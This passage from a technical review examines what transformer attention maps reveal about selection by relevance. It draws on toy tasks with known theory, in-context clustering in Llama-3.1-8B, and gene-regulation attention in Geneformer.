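which is zero at both ends and largest near $\omega = 0.41$. At $\omega = 0$, only the last token carries information, so the model gains from attending to that token but not to the rest of its group. At $\omega = 1$, the context has no tokens from the other shape group to filter out. A per-occurrence contrast that is clear for shape at middling noise levels and stays near 1 for colour throughout would be strong evidence that the head selects by relevance.

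The curve for shape does not have to follow the benefit closely, because the value matrix can discount the noise instead. Attention may then stay flat at every $\omega$ without any loss of accuracy.

### A version that flat attention can't solve

Shape codes have four bits, just enough for the value matrix from the earlier construction to solve the task with flat attention. The two-grouping design can therefore show which grouping the attention blocks follow, but not that the blocks are necessary for solving the task.

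A harder version gives each context two hidden shapes, one from each group. Every context token except the last is a clue to one of the two shapes, chosen by a coin flip. The last token is a clue to the shape the model has to name. The colour codes follow the same rule, so shape and colour remain interchangeable except for which one is the answer.

A flat head passes on only the average of the context, and this average hardly depends on which token came last. Suppose $n_A$ of the 256 tokens belong to group A. Given only the average, the probability that the last token is one of them is $n_A/256$. The best strategy is to bet on the larger group, which gives an accuracy of at most

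$$\frac{1}{2} + \frac{\mathbb{E}\,|n_A - 128|}{256} \approx 0.525$$

This ceiling applies to any head whose attention weights don't depend on the query, including one with an attention sink. If a one-layer model without a residual connection achieves accuracy above the ceiling, that proves its attention weights depend on the query.

A model could usually answer correctly without selecting by cluster. For example, a head could put a modest share of its attention weight on the query token itself and spread the rest evenly. The query's value vector could then raise the scores of all the answers in the query's group, while the average of the context would separate the answers within that group. The attention map would have a bright diagonal and no blocks.

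### Parents in a causal graph

For some published tasks, theory predicts the attention weights. Nichani, Damian and Lee (2024), in *How Transformers Learn Causal Structure with Gradient Descent*, studied sequences in which some positions have a parent, an earlier position whose token sets the probabilities for the token at the later position. The graph of parents is the same in every sequence, but each sequence has its own table of transition probabilities. The last token is random, and the model has to predict what would follow it under that sequence's table. It can do this by finding the tokens whose parents match the last token and counting how often each token appears among them.

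The construction solves the task with two attention layers. In the first layer, every position with a parent gives that parent a weight close to 1. A position without a parent spreads its weight evenly over itself and all earlier positions, so if the fifth token had no parent, it would give 0.2 to each of the first five positions. In the second layer, the last token attends equally to all tokens whose parents match it.

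The trained networks matched this. With ten token types and sequences of 20 tokens, the part of the first layer's attention matrix that links positions converged to the graph, and the other entries stayed small. With two or three parents per token and one head per parent, each head learned a different parent.

Positions without parents serve as a control within the map. If the first layer generally attended more to certain positions, the rows for positions without parents would show it too.

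The first layer finds the parent by its position rather than by the token's identity, so only the second layer selects in the sense used here. Although a first-layer attention map would be excellent evidence about the graph, it would therefore be no evidence of selection by content.

The derivation also bears on co-occurrence. During the first stage of training in a simplified model, the gradient favours attention from position $i$ to position $j$ according to

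$$g_{ij} = \mathbb{E}_\pi\Big[\sum_{s,s'} \frac{\pi(s' \mid s)}{\mu_\pi(s')}\, P(s_j = s,\, s_i = s')\Big] - 1$$

Here $\pi(s' \mid s)$ is the probability that $s'$ follows $s$, and $\mu_\pi(s')$ is the overall frequency of $s'$. The last factor is the joint probability that the two tokens occupy positions $j$ and $i$. For a parent, $g_{ij}$ equals a form of mutual information, which measures how strongly two tokens depend on each other. A grandparent influences a token only through the token's parent, so its mutual information with the token can't exceed the parent's, and the parent's score grows fastest.

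The gradient rewards co-occurrence only when it helps with the answer, so attention does not simply follow statistical dependence. This is a narrower claim than the one Jiang and colleagues make with Lemma 6. The first factor in the formula comes from the loss and describes how the *answer* depends on the last token. It combines with co-occurrence to give mutual information only because the same table generates both the context and the answer. If an independently drawn table generated the answer, the formula would give zero for every pair of positions, however strongly the context tokens depended on one another. This is an extreme case, because the context would then hold no useful information about the answer.

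### Random walks on a circle

Attention doesn't always go to the most informative token. In *Towards Understanding Transformers in Learning Random Walks*, Shi and Cao (2025) trained a one-layer transformer to predict the next position of a walker on a circle who moves clockwise with probability $p$ and anticlockwise otherwise. The next position depends only on the current one, so the ideal head puts all its weight on the most recent token, and the value matrix supplies the probabilities of the two possible moves.

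They proved that training reaches this solution for every $p$ strictly between 0 and 1, given more than four positions on the circle and a long enough sequence. The weight on the most recent token approaches 1 exponentially fast with sequence length. In their experiment with six positions, 96 observed steps and $p = 0.5$, the measured weight was close to 1 after 50 training steps. Accuracy was close to 50%, the best possible for a fair coin.

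With $p = 1$, the walker always moves clockwise, so the next position is certain. Yet the theory predicts equal weights on all 96 tokens and an accuracy of one in six, and the experiment matched both predictions. This happens because all parameters started at zero, which made attention flat and let the value matrix learn only from the average of the tokens. In 96 steps, the walker visits each of the six positions exactly 16 times, so the average is the same whatever comes next. The value matrix learns nothing from it, and training therefore doesn't shift attention toward any token.

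Flat attention can give the right answer in the basic latent concept task, but here it is a sign that training failed. The researcher therefore needs the model's accuracy to interpret a flat map.

Small random starting values break the symmetry but don't solve the problem quickly. With these values, Shi and Cao found that accuracy approached its optimum after about 400 training steps for $p = 0.5$, but was still below 100% after 1,000 steps for $p = 1$.

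The deterministic walk also shows that a task can have several equally relevant tokens. If the walker always moves clockwise, any one token and its position in the sequence determine all the others. A head could predict perfectly by attending only to the fortieth token, if its value matrix shifted the walker's location by the right number of steps. A test that counted only attention to the most recent token would miss this solution.

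Shi and Cao found the same problem using two simple questions about fruit. One asks which of two fruits appears more often in a list of five. The average of the words helps answer this question, and the model came close to 100% accuracy within 100 training steps. The other asks which fruit the speaker prefers, given either "I prefer an apple to an orange" or the reverse. Both versions contain the same words, so the average is identical, and accuracy stayed around 50% over the same period.

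The proposed task with two hidden shapes should avoid this problem. The average of its context narrows the answer to those two shapes but can't show which is correct, so the value matrix has something to learn while attention is still flat.

### Mixtures of earlier tokens

Relevance can also change from one sequence to the next. In *Transformers Learn Latent Mixture Models In-Context via Mirror Descent*, D'Angelo and Flammarion (2026) generated each token from one of the $m$ tokens before it. Hidden mixture weights determine how often each distance, or lag, is used. Because these weights are new in every sequence while the table of transition probabilities stays the same, the model can store the table in its parameters but has to infer the weights from the context.

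Their theoretical solution has three attention layers, and each should produce a different map:

- In the first layer, each token attends to its $m$ predecessors in proportion to how likely each of them was to have produced it, treating all lags as equally common.
- In the second, the last token averages these estimates over the sequence with equal weights.
- In the third, the last token attends to the most recent $m$ tokens according to their estimated mixture weights.

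For a token $y_i$, the predicted weight in the first layer on the token $g$ steps earlier is

$$\frac{\pi(y_{i-g}, y_i)}{\sum_{h=1}^{m} \pi(y_{i-h}, y_i)}$$

In the sequence "A B C" with two lags, if C follows A with probability 0.6 and follows B with probability 0.2, the first layer should give A a weight of 0.75 and B a weight of 0.25. These weights are the same even in a sequence where only the immediately preceding token ever matters, so A has the brighter cell although B produced C. The second layer's map has to be flat because that layer combines evidence from the whole sequence. Only the third layer's map shows the relevance of each lag directly, so a reader who looked for it in the first two maps would be misled even though the network works as designed.

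D'Angelo and Flammarion trained three-layer networks and compared their attention maps on 64-token sequences with the predicted maps. The positions of the bright and dark cells matched closely, both in a simplified architecture that stores each layer's output separately and in a standard one. They also compared the first layer's learned attention matrix numerically with the true transition table, which is stronger evidence than visual similarity.

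The fit was looser in deeper networks. With five layers, the network's prediction error closely tracked that of a two-step version of the algorithm, but on long sequences the network's error varied between the three random starts. D'Angelo and Flammarion claim only that the two perform comparably, since similar errors don't show that the network performs the same calculation.

### Clusters of points

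In other work, the clusters are groups of points in space and the model receives no labels. *Attention-based clustering* (Maulen-Soto, Boyer and Marion, 2025) draws each token from one of two equally common clusters whose centres are at right angles. The model has two heads without a softmax and is trained to reconstruct each token from the whole context. Each head is a single vector $\mu$, and its weight from token $x$ to token $x'$ is proportional to $(x \cdot \mu)(\mu \cdot x')$. If $\mu$ is the centre of one cluster, tokens from that cluster attend to each other and give little weight to the rest.

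The theory predicts that each head will converge to a different centre, up to its sign, if its starting vector is at right angles to the other head's centre. Ten runs from such starting points matched this prediction. The experiments measured the distance between each head's vector and the true centres, which is more precise than reading a heat map.

From general starting points, however, each head learned a mixture of both centres. This doesn't mean that the model failed to find the clusters. In the noiseless case, the conditions that Maulen-Soto and colleagues derive for the best solutions allow the two heads to rotate together. Suppose one head is the sum of the two centres and the other is their difference, both scaled to length one. Leaving out a common factor, the weights are:

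| | Same cluster | Other cluster |
|---|---|---|
| First head | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Second head | 0.5 | −0.5 |
| Sum of both heads | 1 | 0 |

The first head's map is uniform, but the sum of the two heads' maps separates the clusters perfectly. The output is the same as if each head represented one cluster. Adding the maps is valid here because both heads pass on the tokens unchanged, but it could mislead in an ordinary transformer, where each head has its own value matrix.

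The training objective included an extra term that penalised heads for responding to the same token, and this made each head settle on one centre. A map with one cluster per head can therefore reflect the choice of training objective rather than a requirement of the task.

Maulen-Soto and colleagues also show that an attention layer can cluster approximately with no trained parameters. If the query, key and value matrices all leave their input unchanged, the weight between two tokens depends on the dot product of their vectors, which is larger on average for tokens in the same cluster. A map of this untrained layer would already have blocks. So when the inputs already contain clusters, a block shows that the head preserves them but doesn't show that it learned them. In the model of Jiang and colleagues, the embeddings start out random, so the clusters have to come from training.

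Park, Clarkson and colleagues (2026), in *Leaner Transformers Can Easily Learn to Cluster*, started from Lloyd's algorithm for $k$-means clustering, which assigns each point to its nearest centre, moves each centre to the mean of its points, and repeats. They proved that attention can carry out these steps exactly if the softmax is sharp enough to always pick the best match. Each point then gives its nearest centre a weight of 1, and each centre attends equally to its own points and not at all to the others.

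The trained models, which use an ordinary softmax, don't necessarily work this way. After one step, most of them had a lower clustering error than one step of Lloyd's algorithm, so they can't have been copying it exactly. Applying the same layer repeatedly also made the results diverge, although the theoretical layer can be repeated indefinitely. The models improved over several steps only when Park and colleagues fed the new centres back in as fresh input each time. Models trained on points from a Cauchy distribution, which has extreme outliers, did worse than a single Lloyd step even on new Cauchy data.

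The experiments measure clustering error but don't compare the learned attention weights with the predicted ones. They show that these transformers can learn to cluster, but not that their attention has the blocks in the construction.

### From small models to large ones

Some attention patterns found in small models also appear in deeper ones. Gonon and colleagues trained networks with 2 to 32 layers and contexts of up to 1,024 tokens on Gaussian match-and-copy. Whenever a network solved the task, it had a head that attends to the previous token and, in a later layer, an induction head. The researchers also retrained only the input and output embeddings of a trained network on Omniglot, a collection of handwritten characters. The network adapted quickly, which suggests that the attention pattern wasn't specific to Gaussian data.

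The strength of a pattern is less likely to carry over from a small model to a large one. In a simplified attention model, Gonon and colleagues found that the parameters could keep growing after the training loss had become very small, making attention increasingly concentrated on the matching token. The contrast in a heat map then depends partly on how long the model was trained, so comparing contrast between a small model and a large one would reveal little about which relies more on selection.

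The theory's simplifications of training and architecture also matter. Nichani and colleagues proved their result for a model whose first layer is trained before its second, although they trained all parts together in their experiments. Their networks store each layer's output in separate entries, whereas a standard transformer adds it to the existing vector, where different kinds of information can overlap. D'Angelo and Flammarion's results with standard networks show that predictions from the simpler architecture can still hold despite this difference, at least with three layers and one head per layer.

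A residual connection would remove the 52.5% accuracy ceiling in the proposed two-shape task. The last token's vector would reach the output directly and could raise the score of every answer in its group. Flat attention could then supply the evidence that separates the answers within the group. High accuracy in a standard transformer would therefore no longer prove that the head uses the query, and the researcher would have to flatten the head's attention to test whether it does.

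In natural text, it is uncertain which words belong to which group. *How Do Transformers Learn Topic Structure* (Li, Li and Risteski, 2023) compared attention between same-topic words and other words alongside a theory about a single attention layer. But attention between same-topic words was higher in both the small model and the pretrained ones.

But a topic model sorts words by which documents they appear in, so words with the same topic tend to occur together by definition. The test therefore lacks a second grouping with the same co-occurrence but a different relevance to the answer. A better test would compare same-topic pairs with different-topic pairs that occur together equally often and at similar distances. If same-topic words still received more attention, co-occurrence alone could not explain it, although the experiment would not show whether the model's predictions depend on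 the difference in attention.

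## Pretrained models: clustering in language models and gene networks

Researchers also find clusters in the attention maps of models that weren't built for the test. Two such cases have an advantage over topics in natural text, because the groups don't depend on which words occur together. In one, a program draws data points from known clusters, and a language model has to sort them. In the other, the tokens are genes, and laboratory experiments show which genes affect one another.

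### Sorting points in a prompt

In *In-Context Clustering with Large Language Models*, Wang, Ren and Wilson (2025) gave language models a list of points as text, stated the number of clusters and asked for a label for each point. They placed the cluster centres at random and scattered 10 to 50 points around them. The points followed a t-distribution, which can be close to normal or produce extreme outliers, depending on its degrees of freedom. Because cluster labels are arbitrary, the researchers scored each answer under the most favourable matching of its labels to the true ones.

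They examined the attention of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, averaged over the heads of each layer. Averaging probably hid little here, because most heads had similar patterns. A point such as (3.14, −7.20) takes up several tokens, so the researchers also had to pool token weights into one number for each pair of points. If $T_i$ is the set of tokens that spell out point $i$, and $n_i$ is how many there are, the cell for points $i$ and $j$ is

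$$A_{ij} = \frac{1}{n_i\, n_j} \sum_{k \in T_i}\, \sum_{l \in T_j} a_{kl}$$

For a point with two tokens and another with three, this is the mean of six weights. Taking the mean instead of the sum keeps points with more digits from looking brighter.

In most middle layers, the pooled map had clear blocks that matched the clusters, but heads could produce these blocks without comparing distances. Points in the same cluster often share a minus sign or a leading digit, so a head that attends to earlier copies of the same token would favour the right cluster. A head that attends mostly to nearby tokens would do the same if the points in each cluster were listed together. Wang and colleagues don't describe the order of the points. When they shuffled the points, the fine-tuned model's answers changed little, but they report no such test for the attention maps and show no map of an untrained network.

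### Clustering the attention matrix

To measure how well the blocks matched the clusters, the researchers applied spectral clustering to the map. This algorithm treats each cell as the strength of a link between two points and divides the points into groups with strong links within them and weak links between them. To correct for Llama's mask, which inflates the weights in early rows, the researchers scaled each row to sum to one, multiplied it by the number of points visible from that row, and made the map symmetric.

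With the best layer, this reached 85% accuracy, compared with 74% for the model's written answers. Both figures match the averages for two clusters of nearly normal data in one, two and three dimensions. The table also gives averages for the data with the most extreme outliers, and for the same model after fine-tuning on about 100,000 clustering examples.

| Model and data | Attention, best layer | Attention, layer 23 | Model's own answers |
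|---|---|---|---|
| Pretrained, nearly normal | 85% | 84% | 74% |
| Pretrained, extreme outliers | 73% | 69% | 67% |
| Fine-tuned, nearly normal | 91% | 89% | 97% |
| Fine-tuned, extreme outliers | 81% | 76% | 91% |

"Best layer" means the layer with the highest accuracy on the test data, so the same true labels are used to choose the layer and to score it. The model has 32 layers, so the attention result is the best of 32 scores, while the written answers are scored only once. If all the layers were equally good and their errors were independent, the highest score would exceed their true accuracy by about two standard errors, or four points here. The bias is probably smaller because the layers share test data.

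Using layer 23 throughout removes most of this advantage. On nearly normal data, attention's lead over the written answers falls only from 10.7 to 9.3 points, so that lead isn't an artefact of choosing the layer. With extreme outliers, the lead falls from 6.0 to 1.7 points. Wang and colleagues don't explain why they picked layer 23, so even the smaller leads may be slightly overstated.

Accuracies around 70% may also be weaker evidence of clustering than they appear, because the clusters had random sizes. If every split between two clusters was equally likely, putting all the points in one cluster would score about 75% on average. The paper reports neither the size distribution nor this baseline.

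### Information present and information used

Spectral clustering tests whether information can be recovered from the attention weights. It doesn't test whether the model uses that information, which would require changing the information and checking whether the model's answers change. The algorithm runs outside the model on a whole attention matrix from a layer the researcher chose, and nothing suggests that Llama performs the same calculation when it writes its labels.

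Attention can also show clusters easily in this task, because the prompt already contains them. For two clusters in three dimensions, $k$-means applied directly to the numbers reached 99% accuracy on nearly normal data, while the pretrained model's best attention layer reached 88%. Any layer that gives similar tokens similar vectors will keep some of this structure.

Wang and colleagues also plotted the attention from each written label to the data and to earlier labels. This is more relevant to whether the model uses the clusters than the attention between data points is. In the pretrained model, these parts of the map had no clusters. After fine-tuning, clusters appeared there too, and the written answers became much more accurate. The researchers suggest that pretraining had taught the model which points are similar but not how to turn this into labels.

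That explanation fits, though the missing blocks don't prove that the pretrained model ignored the clusters. A label could attend only to its own data point, whose vector already contains information from other members of its cluster. The map would then show a bright diagonal even though the model was still using the earlier blocks.

The results for one-dimensional data fit less well with the idea that better blocks produce better answers. Across all seven types of data, fine-tuning raised the average accuracy of the written answers from 72% to 89%. The average for the best attention layer rose only from 73% to 74%, and the average for layer 23 fell by about a point. Most of the improvement must therefore have come from something that clustering the attention between data points doesn't capture.

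Veikherman, Ventura and colleagues (2026), in *Encoded but Unused*, studied the gap between the information that models encode and the information they use when answering questions about images. They asked the models about an object's colour, material or shape, then used a probe, a small classifier trained on a model's internal vectors, to check those vectors for evidence of the right answer. They estimated that this evidence was present in 84.4% of LLaVA-1.6-7B's errors and 70.0% of Qwen2.5-VL-7B's.

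A probe can miss evidence or respond to misleading cues, so they also calculated a lower bound on the share of errors in which the evidence is present. Suppose a probe finds no evidence in 15% of errors, and would find none in at least 60% of cases where the evidence is missing. Then the evidence is missing in at most 0.15 / 0.60 = 25% of errors and present in at least 75%. They estimated the rate that is 60% in this example from images in which they had made the evidence harder to see. The lower bounds were 77.5% for LLaVA and 61.0% for Qwen, assuming the probe finds nothing at least as often when evidence is missing as it does in the altered images.

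They then increased the attention weight on the object's region, which corrected errors twice as often where the probe had found evidence as where it hadn't. A comparable test for in-context clustering would change the attention between data points and check the labels, but Wang and colleagues didn't intervene on attention.

### Attention between genes

Single-cell models are transformers trained on measurements of how active each gene is in individual cells. Geneformer represents each cell as a text whose tokens are genes ranked by activity. Averaging attention over thousands of cells gives a map with genes on both axes. Researchers often take a high attention weight between two genes as a sign that one regulates the other, meaning it raises or lowers the other's activity.

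The preprint *Systematic Evaluation of Single-Cell Foundation Model Interpretability Reveals Attention Captures Co-Expression* (Kendiukhov, 2026) tested this interpretation against experiments with CRISPRi, a technique that turns down one gene at a time. For each of 280 genes turned down in K562 cells, a line of human leukaemia cells, Kendiukhov ranked about 2,000 other genes by their attention score. The AUROC of this ranking is the probability that a gene whose activity changed ranks above one whose activity didn't, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

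| Ranking of the other genes | AUROC |
|---|---|
| Attention, layer 13 | 0.704 |
| Correlation of activity with the altered gene | 0.703 |
| Share of cells in which the gene goes undetected | 0.81 |
| Average activity of the gene | 0.84 |
| Variance of the gene's activity | 0.88 |

Kendiukhov had chosen layer 13 in advance, using data from brain tissue, so the result for attention doesn't suffer from the bias of picking the best layer. Attention and correlation were statistically indistinguishable, but all three properties of single genes did much better. (The single-gene figures come from 151 of the experiments, on which correlation scored 0.696.)

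Ranking genes by variance gives the same order whichever gene the experiment turned down. This ranking contains no information about pairs of genes, yet it predicts the results better than either pairwise score. Some genes change in many experiments, much as an attention sink receives weight from many queries. An attention map can reach a fairly good AUROC by giving these genes high weights in every row.

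Kendiukhov tested whether attention adds predictive information by first fitting a model to the three single-gene properties, which together reached an AUROC of 0.895. Adding the attention score changed the AUROC by −0.0004, with a confidence interval from −0.001 to 0. Kendiukhov says the 559,720 gene pairs give this test high statistical power, but pairs from the same experiment aren't independent. The narrow confidence interval is better evidence that any gain was negligible.

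The result held when Kendiukhov tested on genes left out of the fitting and when a more flexible model replaced the linear one. When each gene that changed was compared only with genes of similar activity and variance, the AUROC for attention fell to 0.609, and attention still added nothing to the single-gene properties. These tests used one attention score per pair, so a richer combination of heads and layers might still help.

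### What the head ablations measured

Kendiukhov also ranked Geneformer's 324 heads by how well their attention matched TRRUST, a database of documented regulatory pairs, and removed the highest-ranked ones. The AUROC was 0.704 for the intact model, 0.704 without the top five or ten heads, 0.703 without the top twenty and 0.701 without the top fifty. None of these differences was significant, but removing twenty random heads significantly lowered the AUROC to 0.697. Kendiukhov concluded that the supposedly regulatory heads matter less than random ones.

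The trouble is that Kendiukhov's AUROC measures how well the remaining attention weights predicted the experiments, not how well Geneformer performed any task of its own. The intact model's 0.704 is the value for layer 13, so the weights presumably came from that layer again. If so, nothing the model computes after layer 13's attention weights can affect the score.

This would explain several of the null results. Removing all 18 heads in layer 14 left the AUROC at exactly 0.704, as did removing the feed-forward step in layer 15 or in layers 13 to 15. An ablation in the feed-forward step of layer 8, which comes earlier, did lower it. The match with TRRUST was best in the late layers, so the highest-ranked heads are probably mostly there, while a random set includes more heads that feed into layer 13. The contrast with random heads was also unstable, since removing fifty random heads had no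 significant effect.

Kendiukhov's check that the interventions had worked gives better evidence about whether the model uses its attention patterns. Flattening the attention of the ten highest-ranked heads changed the model's final outputs about twenty times as much as flattening that of ten random heads. The patterns of these heads therefore affect what Geneformer computes, though we would expect heads near the end of a network to have a larger direct effect whether or not they encode regulation.

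A companion study, *Sparse autoencoders reveal organized biological knowledge but minimal regulatory logic* (Kendiukhov, 2026), measured the model's own output. A sparse autoencoder is a second network that breaks a model's internal vectors into many features, each active only occasionally. Kendiukhov selected 50 features in layer 11 that matched known biological functions and removed them one at a time. For the median feature, the outputs changed 2.36 times as much for genes with the matching function as for other genes.

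So Geneformer does use some of the biological information in its vectors, but there was little evidence that it uses information about gene regulation. Kendiukhov tested 48 transcription factors, which are proteins that control the activity of other genes, and only three produced feature responses specific to their known targets. Adding cells from other tissues to the autoencoder's training data raised this number to five.

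### Pooling different kinds of cells

Averaging over cells can hide a relationship that exists in only some of them. Suppose two genes are linked in $n_1$ out of $N$ cells, with a strength of $\rho_1$, and unrelated in the rest. Kendiukhov's approximation for the pooled strength is

$$\rho_{\text{pool}} \approx \frac{n_1}{N}\,\rho_1$$

If a link has a strength of 0.6 in 200 cells and 0 in the other 800, its average strength is 0.12. The average falls further as researchers add other kinds of cells, even though the link in the original 200 hasn't changed.

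Kendiukhov's remedy is to group similar cells, compute the scores within each group, and then combine them, for example by taking the maximum. In the example, a group that contained exactly the right 200 cells would restore the score to 0.6. But taking the maximum also inflates scores that come from noise. For an unrelated pair, the correlation over 1,000 cells varies by about 0.03 around zero, but the largest of five correlations over 200 cells each averages about 0.08. A noise score of that size is easy to tell apart from 0.6 but could be mistaken for a weak link.

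In the main text, Kendiukhov reports that grouping improved the recovery of known regulatory pairs by a factor of up to 1.85 in brain data. The supplement gives the same factor for simulated cells, where the program supplied the correct groups and F1 rose from 0.486 to 0.900. The gains on Geneformer's real attention to 497 brain cells were far smaller. The largest gain raised one layer's AUROC from 0.529 to 0.590, and the average over all 18 layers was about 0.015. Layer 13, the best layer, didn't improve. These figures use the best of several grouping methods for each layer, which inflates them slightly.

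The evidence that dilution harms real attention maps is also mixed. When Kendiukhov increased the number of kidney cells given to scGPT, another single-cell model, from 200 to 1,000, the top-scoring pairs matched the database less well, as measured by F1, in all nine runs. But the AUROC over the full ranking rose from 0.86 with 200 cells to 0.93 with 3,000. Only 51 of about 3.7 million possible pairs were in the database, so F1 was always close to zero and a few pairs could change it.

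### Results in favour of attention

In RPE1 cells, which come from the retina, attention in layer 15 outperformed correlation across more than 1,100 altered genes, with an AUROC of 0.748 compared with 0.658. The comparison depended on which genes the rankings included. For 418 altered genes that Kendiukhov tested both ways, attention trailed correlation by 0.024 with the full set of genes and led by 0.168 with only the 2,000 most variable ones.

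Attention also had a small advantage in K562 cells at layer 15, where it scored 0.743. Kendiukhov checked this by choosing the layer on one part of the data and testing it on another, and layer 15 was the best layer every time. But in an experiment that increased gene activity instead of reducing it, attention did worse than correlation, scoring 0.55 against 0.65.

The result for single-gene properties still held. In RPE1 cells, those properties together reached 0.942, and adding attention raised this by 0.0001. Attention seems to have beaten correlation in these cells because it tracked single-gene properties more closely.

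Attention contains information about regulation that correlation lacks, which is the strongest result in its favour. In K562 cells, layer 15 recovered known regulatory pairs with an AUROC of 0.750, compared with 0.649 for correlation. When Kendiukhov controlled for how similarly two genes behave, 97% of the association between attention and known regulation remained. In another analysis, controlling for the properties of single genes removed about 76% of the above-chance signal at layer 13. The main confounder is therefore the properties of individual genes, not the correlation between genes, contrary to the preprint's title. In July 2026, BMC Genomics published a peer-reviewed version, Kendiukhov's *Systematic evaluation of single-cell foundation model interpretability* (2026), with a more accurate subtitle: attention scores add nothing to gene-level features when predicting the targets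 of perturbations.

### How far each case gets with the four claims

| Claim | Clustering in Llama | Regulation in Geneformer |
|---|---|---|
| The map has the pattern | Well supported | Supported, more strongly in late layers |
| Training produced it | Fine-tuning strengthened it, but no untrained map | No untrained map, and single-gene effects explain much of it |
| It follows the relevant groups | Only one grouping tested | Little support beyond single-gene properties |
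| The answers depend on it | Not tested | Attention affects the output, but no test links this to regulation |

The clustering study supports the first claim better because it fixes the groups in advance and measures how well the map recovers them. The single-cell study does more to test rival explanations, and its controls show why a map that recovers known groups may still be of little use. For example, known regulators differ in how many targets they have. When Kendiukhov shuffled the targets but kept each regulator's number of targets the same, attention at layer 13 still scored 0.63, compared with 0.66 for the real pairs.

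Wang and colleagues already have a task that could test the third claim. They fine-tuned a vision-language model to sort images by whichever property the prompt names, and one version reached 98.6% accuracy for objects and 81.0% for colours. Comparing attention maps for the same images under both instructions would show whether the blocks match the requested grouping. The instruction has to come before the images, because otherwise the mask would stop it from affecting the attention between them.

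For gene models, Rezaei Jafari, Lazard and colleagues (2026), in *Attribution-based diagnostics for single-cell foundation models*, propose starting from a prediction instead of an attention map. They call attention "output-agnostic" because the weights are the same whichever output is being explained. Their method traces one output, such as the predicted type of a cell, back through the network and scores how much each input gene contributed to it. When they classified subtypes of blood cells, known marker genes ranked higher for correct predictions than for incorrect ones.

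Assigning credit doesn't change the network, so it can't replace an intervention either. A direct test of the fourth claim would be to flatten Geneformer's late attention heads and compare how much its outputs change for a regulator's known targets and for other genes of similar activity and variance. If the targets changed no more than the matched genes, the heads would affect the model's outputs for some reason other than regulation.
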